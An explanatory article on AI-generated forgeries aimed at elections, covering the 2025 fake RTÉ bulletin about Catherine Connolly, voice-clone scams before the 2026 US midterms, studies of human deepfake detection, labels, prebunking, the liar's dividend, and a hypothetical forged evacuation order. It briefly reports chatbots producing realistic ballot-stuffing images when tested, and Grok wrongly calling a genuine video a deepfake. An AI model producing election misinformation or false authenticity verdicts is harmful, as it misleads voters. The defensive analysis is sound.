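On the night of Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, an independent candidate, had left the race. An AI copy of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and a fake political correspondent said that the election was cancelled and that her opponent, Heather Humphreys, would become president by default.

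The claim that there would be no vote was more dangerous than the claim that Connolly had withdrawn, because anyone who believed it had no reason to go to the polling station. People who believed only the withdrawal claim might still have gone and found out that voting was going ahead.

Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, told RTÉ that the clip was "highly convincing" despite some glitches and out-of-sync sound. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, wrote that he looked at other news sites before he thought to check which Facebook page the video came from. Checking other sites worked because genuine news sites were easy to reach and none of them had the story. The account's name contained the letters "AI", but viewers were evidently not looking at it.

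Connolly called the video "entirely false and malicious" the next day and said she was "absolutely still a candidate", according to The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race*. She also complained to the Electoral Commission. The commission gave more general advice, urging voters to ask who was telling them something and why, and to consider other sources, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. A plain statement that voting would go ahead on Friday would have helped people more, and the commission was the obvious body to make it.

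Accounts differ on the video's reach and removal. The Irish Times (2025) reported that it stayed up for almost 12 hours and received nearly 200 shares, and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company. RTÉ dated the removal to Tuesday, which fits less well with a video that appeared that night. The Journal reported more than 160,000 Facebook views, while Osborne, in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*, reported almost 30,000. The counts may date from different times or cover different copies.

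The platforms had plenty of time to notice the group. According to O'Connor, it had been publishing AI videos about the election and other topics for weeks, and an X account that posted similar ones had disappeared in September. Some of the videos had been on YouTube for over a month, and the channel was still active on Wednesday morning, after Meta had acted. YouTube had labelled some of the videos as synthetic, but Facebook had not.

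Irish law offered Connolly little help. A lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) said that no existing law fully protects a person's voice, image and likeness. A bill that would provide some of this protection was already before parliament. But a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the two days left before voting, so how quickly the platforms acted mattered more than the law.

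### Before the votes of 2026

On 31 August 2026, about two months before the US midterm elections of 3 November, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, to call cellphones without consent. It argued that this would help groups reach more voters and in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the change would open "a huge opportunity for abuse" close to election day.

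Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied, but the consent rule is easier to enforce because a regulator only has to show that the recipient never agreed to the call, not that the caller meant to deceive. Frequent AI calls from real campaigns would also have made a fake one harder to spot. In late October an FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

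Before the midterms, the FBI also warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices and setting up false voter registration pages to steal money and personal data, according to *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). Someone who filled in a false page could also lose their chance to vote if they believed they had registered and learned otherwise only at the polling place.

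Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 AI-made advertisements and no federal rules on their use. When researchers tested whether chatbots would help make election misinformation, several produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

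Brazil held a general election in October 2026, four months after attackers hijacked its phone alert system. In a July newsletter, the consultancy Control Risks (2026) treated the breach as an election risk and warned that attackers could use public messaging systems to confuse voters or make them doubt the results.

### What is known about the votes

| Case | First known appearance | Known reach | First public denial | Result |
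|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Eve of the vote or polling day | Unknown | By Nigar, time not reported | Nigar won; Begum lost by under 3,000 votes |
| Biden call, 2024 | About a day and a half before | 9,581 calls | At most 22 hours later | Biden won easily |
| FBI terror clip, 2024 | The day before, at the latest | Unknown | Election day | No measured effect |
| Connolly video, 2025 | Two and a half days before | 30,000 to 160,000 views | The next day | Connolly won in a landslide |

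Fortune (2024) reported Kramer's argument that his call had not suppressed turnout because Biden won the primary by a wide margin. The margin shows that the call did not change the winner, but not how many people it kept at home, since it reflects only votes cast. The three voters who sued him had all recognised the call as fake, and all of them voted. They are not a representative sample, because people who believed the message had less reason to look for a lawyer.

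Turnout in Ireland was 45.8%, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies elections. The rise makes it unlikely that the forgery greatly reduced turnout, but it doesn't rule out a small reduction, because the candidates and the campaign were different. Anger at the forgery could even have led some of Connolly's supporters to vote.

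Researchers could learn more from New Hampshire than from the other cases because American election offices record who voted and the calling company kept records of its calls. Comparing turnout among the people it called with turnout among similar Democrats it didn't call would give a rough estimate of how many people the message kept at home. No such study seems to have appeared. The company made fewer than 10,000 calls, and many probably went unanswered, so the comparison would detect only a fairly strong effect.

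### Why election day is different from a missile alert

A voter who stays home because of a forged warning and learns the truth after the polls close cannot get that vote back. People in Hawaii who hid during the false missile alert of 2018 could at least carry on with their day once they learned there was no missile, though many were badly shaken. The magistrate judge who recommended the injunction in Kramer's case similarly reasoned that money could not repair the harm that further interference with the plaintiffs' voting rights would cause.

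Correction time in an election therefore means little without knowing how much time is left to vote. The denial of the Biden call took up to 22 hours, far longer than Hawaii's 38 minutes, but still came before the polls opened. A denial on the evening of election day could be much quicker and still come too late for everyone who had stayed at home. This gives forgers a reason to wait until the last moment, as the makers of the Bangladeshi videos did. But if they wait, fewer people will see the message and, where early voting is allowed, many will already have voted.

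A forged election message is also harder for officials to notice than a false emergency alert. Hawaii's alert set off thousands of emergency calls within minutes, but people who believe that an election has been called off, or that their polling place is unsafe, may do nothing, and officials can't easily tell them from people who never meant to vote. The New Hampshire call came to light quickly partly because it gave recipients a phone number to call.

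False election announcements can also be hard to correct because no single office can reassure every voter. In Hawaii, one agency knew that there was no missile and could reach every phone that had received the warning, but thousands of county and town offices run American elections. The FBI could say that it had issued no terror warning, but only a local office could tell voters whether their polling place was open. One fake video can frighten people in every state, and each office then has to reassure its own voters, most of whom probably don't follow it on social media. When the fake announces a candidate's withdrawal, the candidate is the best person to deny it, but even a clear denial may not reach people who get their news from other sources.

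Finally, officials cannot easily hold the vote again. A court might order a new election if a forgery had plainly decided the result, but it would want evidence that enough people had stayed away or switched their votes because of it. Nobody appears to have collected such evidence in Begum's seat, where the margin was under 3,000 votes.

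## Testing the defences against forged announcements

A forger who imitates an election office on Facebook doesn't use the alert system, so firewalls, strong passwords and requiring two people to send an alert cannot stop the message. Defences against this kind of forgery have to work through the people who see it, the platforms that carry it or the officials whose names it uses. Researchers have tested several of these defences in experiments, and by late 2026 governments and platforms had unevenly adopted some of them.

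### Asking people to spot the fake

Advice on deepfakes usually tells viewers to look for flaws such as odd hands, stiff bodies or lips that don't match the words. Such flaws gave away the 2022 deepfake of Zelensky, but recent generators produce far fewer of them.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a forged announcement. It contains 271 real clips of one person speaking in public, including official statements and studio interviews, and 2,420 fakes from seven recent AI models. People correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. Automatic detectors did little better than chance, so an election office can't rely on software to identify forgeries either.

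The real clips that people rejected may matter as much as the fakes they missed. If one in 100 apparently official videos were fake, viewers with these success rates would reject about 5 of the 10 fakes in every 1,000 videos, but also about 238 of the 990 real ones. Only about one in 46 rejected videos would be fake. People are presumably less suspicious in daily life than in an experiment about fakes, so they would reject fewer real videos and miss more fake ones. But a campaign that made people look harder for fakes could also lead them to ignore a genuine evacuation order.

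Other experiments give better results, though seldom by much. Someone who guessed would be right about half the time. *As good as chance* pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 studies of still pictures. For *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged real footage mixed with clips from Veo 3 and two other AI tools. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) also tested people on video and reports an unusually good result. For *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues showed 110 people two sets of older deepfakes, gave them feedback and tested them again.

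| Study | What people judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| *As good as chance* | Sound, pictures, text and video | 55.5%; 65.1% with training or other help |
| Stockner and colleagues | Still pictures of faces | 56.1%; 62.2% in experiments meant to improve detection |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Recent AI video and real footage | 60% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake and real video | 76% |
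| Hashmi and colleagues | Two sets of older deepfakes | 63.3% and 59.5% at first; 68.0% and 68.2% after feedback |

Training helps a little, but the benefit may not last as the generators improve. Warnings seem to help even less. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance even when researchers warned them or offered incentives.

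People also overrate their own accuracy, by about 12 percentage points among Hashmi and colleagues' participants. According to *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people who were overconfident about judging AI video were also more inclined to share it. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it suggests that the people who pass on a forged announcement may be those who feel surest that they checked it. Looking for the same news elsewhere is probably a better habit than studying the picture, and it exposed both the fake Pentagon explosion and the false Irish news bulletin.

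### Labels and signed media

Content credentials let a viewer check where a file came from, much as the signature on a US emergency alert does. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made and signs both, so the viewer's software can detect later changes. The format follows a standard called C2PA. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, an extension to the standard lets publishers attach their identity to a file. A county could use this to sign its own videos.

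However, a screen recording does not carry the record, and a platform can strip it from an uploaded file. OpenAI said it added content credentials to every video from Sora, its video app. But when the Washington Post tested a Sora video on several platforms in October 2025, it concluded that the industry was not using the standard, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Some online services also removed Sora's visible watermark.

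Platforms have improved since then. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts over three weeks for its first audit, also in October 2025, and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram was labelling a larger share. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the pictures and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's AI that Instagram, which Meta owns, had recognised.

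By the time of the second audit, labelling rules had taken effect or were on the way in California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam. These rules should make ordinary AI content easier to recognise, but they will help less against forgers, who can choose a program that leaves no mark.

A missing signature means little while most genuine official videos don't have one either. Credentials would help voters only if an office signed everything it published and people knew to expect a signature. Even then, an intruder with the office's key could sign a false video.

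### A public list of genuine alerts

A government could also publish a page listing the time, area and full text of every official alert. Anyone who received a suspicious evacuation order could look for it there. The British government has a page like this for its phone alerts. In the United States, FEMA could build one from the feed of signed alerts it already provides to companies.

The page would have to list every alert almost instantly. If real alerts took ten minutes to appear, people might dismiss a genuine order because they couldn't find it. The page would also have to survive a rush of visitors, unlike the Hawaii agency's website in 2018, which crashed within minutes. It would not expose false alarms like Hawaii's missile alert or hijacked alerts like Brazil's "misantropia" message, because those pass through the official system and would appear on the list as genuine.

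Nobody seems to have tested whether frightened people would use such a list. Many would probably call a relative first, as people did in Hawaii, so the list would help most if journalists and 911 operators had it open and could pass on what it showed.

### Telling voters the facts first

Ukraine's 2022 warning about a fake surrender was prebunking, or warning people of a falsehood in advance. Researchers have tested the method more carefully on claims of election fraud. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, ran three survey experiments in the United States and Brazil.

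The prebunking group read short articles that first warned that some groups were trying to mislead voters, then explained how election safeguards work. Another group read statements by people who had accepted a result that hurt their own side, such as Republican judges who rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits or allies of Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro who acknowledged his defeat. A comparison group read about unrelated subjects such as cooking sauces.

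| Measure | Comparison group | Credible sources | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Republicans who accepted that Biden won in 2020 | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazilians confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Prebunking and credible sources both worked straight away. In the United States, the effects of the credible sources had mostly faded a month or two later, while some effects of prebunking lasted. In Brazil, prebunking also did better on most measures of belief in fraud.

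The third experiment, in the United States, tested whether the opening warning was necessary. The share of people who believed false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to 12.3% among those who read the warning and the facts, and to 10.6% among those who read only the facts. Among Republicans it fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the warning and 19.7% without it. Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts, not the warning, reduced false beliefs, and that the warning may have made some Republicans more sceptical of what followed.

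An election office could apply this by telling voters, for example, that polling places stay open until 8 p.m. and that it posts any change on its website and on polling place doors. That would probably work better than a general warning about deepfakes, which could also make people doubt real announcements.

The experimental conditions favoured the method because participants had to pay attention. They could not leave an article for ten seconds, and they had to answer a question about it, with up to two more attempts if they got it wrong. Voters can ignore a leaflet or scroll past a post. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effects only on people who saw the messages in a controlled experiment. Participants had also heard claims of fraud for years, whereas people who receive a forged evacuation order have only minutes to remember what they read weeks ago.

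### Why a true denial can sound like a false one

Officials who denounce a forgery use much the same words as politicians who falsely call a real recording fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured how well these false denials work. In five experiments between 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of embarrassing remarks that four former politicians had really made. Some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation or a deepfake, while others saw no reply.

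When people had only read about the remarks, the lie modestly raised support for the politician, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In one experiment it cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support also rose among people outside the politician's party. But when people had watched the remarks on video, the lie failed in three of four tests.

If viewers believe a video over a politician who calls it fake, they may also believe a forged video over the official it imitates. Schiff and colleagues suggest that there may be "no truth-teller's dividend either", but they did not test this directly, because every report in their experiments was true. An emergency office also has less reason to lie about an evacuation than a politician has to lie about an offensive remark, and most people would presumably take that into account.

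In their one experiment that included a fact-check, reading it eliminated the liar's gain, although that gain was small to begin with. A bare denial sounds the same whether it is true or false, but independent support is much easier to get for a true one. An election office should therefore try to have the sheriff, a local newsroom and polling place staff confirm its denial.

Video may also have become easier to deny since 2022. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine clips of American state politicians slurring their words. Those who then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at least one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more likely to think the clip had been manipulated. But the apology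 confirmed the scandal, so part of the difference may be due to the apology lowering ratings. Schiff and colleagues used a stricter test, mostly comparing the lie with silence.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had trouble convincing people that he was alive. Social media users claimed that he had died and that his press briefing of 12 March was AI-generated, because one frame seemed to show six fingers on his hand. One post making the claim had nearly five million views, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Forensic researchers soon explained that light on his palm had caused the illusion, but few people noticed the explanation amid the uproar.

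On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how sceptics then argued that his coffee should have spilled. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and a detection company found no sign of AI. Yet Grok, the chatbot on X, called the video a deepfake, and Community Notes, X's user-written corrections, carried unfounded claims about it, according to BOOM. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system of user notes in 2025.

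"Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days, but that count must include people who were mocking or denying the claim, so it is hard to tell how many believed it. Still, the case suggests that another video is a poor way to answer doubts about video. An official would do better to offer something people can check in another way, such as a staffed phone line or an appearance in front of several news organisations.

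### What election offices can prepare

An election office can write most of its denials in advance, because forged messages tend to make a few predictable claims, for example that voting has ended, that a polling place has closed or that a candidate has withdrawn. The office can prepare a short text for each and decide who may publish it without asking anyone else. A rehearsal can then show whether that person has the password and whether the local radio station answers the phone in the evening.

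No experiments seem to have tested such rehearsals. The best evidence comes from false alarms, where staff without a prepared text lost time. Hawaii's manager needed 14 minutes to log in, then write and send two sentences, and officials in Ontario were still approving wording well over an hour after their mistake.

A verified web address gives people somewhere reliable to look. In the United States, only government bodies can register a .gov address. But a video or screenshot often reaches people with no address attached, so they must already know the office's site. Intruders can also put a false statement on the genuine site, as they did at Qatar's news agency.

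American election offices had less federal help against forged announcements in 2026. In every federal election cycle since 2018, the cybersecurity agency CISA had set up a war room to share information with state and local officials, and had updated reporters every few hours. On 3 November 2026 it was to be largely absent, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The safeguards articles in Carey and colleagues' American experiments came from CISA's website, but the agency no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

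Some CISA support returned in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, reported that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day, but that staffing cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. Some offices may also have been reluctant to ask for help. In October, Mannix (2026), in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, described officials' distrust of CISA. The same month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, found that federal cooperation with technology companies had also weakened.

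It is unclear whether any of this made a forgery harder to correct in November. Small offices had the most to lose, because a large state can pay for its own war room, but a town clerk running an election has little time to investigate a video.

### Calling back

A forger can also target staff. Someone with a copy of the county clerk's voice might phone a polling place and order it to close, or tell an alert officer to send a warning.

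Staff can't count on hearing the difference between a real voice and a clone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about four times out of five, and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about three times out of five. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people may do better with a voice they know well, though its listeners heard only strangers. That might protect a deputy who talks to the clerk every day, but not a volunteer who met the clerk once at a training session. Training staff to detect fakes by ear does not look promising either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better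 at telling fake speech from real.

A simpler defence is to hang up and ring the person back on a number the office already holds. This works however good the imitation is. Caller ID doesn't help, since a caller can fake it, as Steve Kramer did with the fake Biden calls. Calling back would probably also have stopped Hawaii's false alert, because the officer was responding to a drill call from a supervisor posing as Pacific Command. A second person in the room adds little protection if both people heard the same forged call.

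Calling a superior to confirm an order takes a minute or two, which is a long time when a missile would land in 12 to 15 minutes, but not when the order is to close a polling place. The check can fail if the superior's line is busy, or if staff are afraid to question someone who sounds angry and important. Managers therefore need to make the call compulsory, so that nobody has to decide whether the boss sounds suspicious. There seem to be no published figures on how many election or emergency offices had such a rule in 2026.

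### A forged evacuation order at 6 p.m.

In a hypothetical county, polls close at 8 p.m. on election day. At 6:00 a Facebook page posts a video of the county's emergency director ordering everyone in the eastern districts to leave at once because of a gas leak. She adds that polling places there have closed. Both the video and the leak are fake. At 6:02 a caller who sounds like the county clerk phones a polling place in the area and tells the manager to lock up.

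The manager follows the rule and rings the clerk's office on the number in the handbook. By 6:04 the polling place staff know the order is false, and the clerk knows someone forged it. The clerk phones the emergency office, which confirms there is no leak. At 6:09 both offices publish a prepared statement with the facts filled in and send it to the sheriff, local radio and every polling place.

| Measure | Does it act by 6:10? |
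|---|---|
| Viewers looking for flaws | Unreliable; people miss about half of such fakes |
| AI labels | Unlikely if the forger used a program that leaves no mark |
| Content credentials | Only if the county already signs every video and viewers know it |
| Removal by the platform | Unlikely; the fake Irish bulletin stayed up for almost 12 hours by one account |
| Public list of alerts | Yes, for people who know about it and can open it |
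| Facts sent to voters beforehand | Yes, for people who remember them |
| Calling back | Yes, at the polling place |
| Prepared denial | Yes, but only for people who follow the county or the radio |

The manager's call matters most in this timeline because it keeps the polling place open and alerts the clerk. Without it, the county might not learn of the video until a resident phoned to ask, which would delay the statement.

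Many people who saw the video would still be on the road at 6:10. The county's only way to reach nearly all of them is to send a real phone alert to the eastern districts. The message "County Emergency Office: NO evacuation. Video is fake. Polling places open until 8 PM." has 86 characters, so it fits even the short version of an American alert. Los Angeles County took about 22 minutes to correct its mistaken evacuation warning by phone. At that speed, this message would arrive at about 6:30, leaving people an hour and a half to turn round and vote.

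Officials might hesitate because the alert would startle people who had never seen the video, and some might take in only the word "evacuation". They might also worry about the cry-wolf effect, though research on it gives little reason to withhold a prompt correction. The harder question is whether the county's rules allow an emergency alert about a forgery. A false order that sends thousands of people onto the roads seems dangerous enough to justify one, but the office should settle that with its lawyers and state officials before election day. In Ontario, arguments over a second alert helped delay the correction for 108 minutes, and the same delay in this county would leave 12 minutes to vote.

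A court might extend voting hours, but that would help only the people who heard about the extension. If the forger waited until 7:45, even a denial within ten minutes would come too late for most of those who had left.
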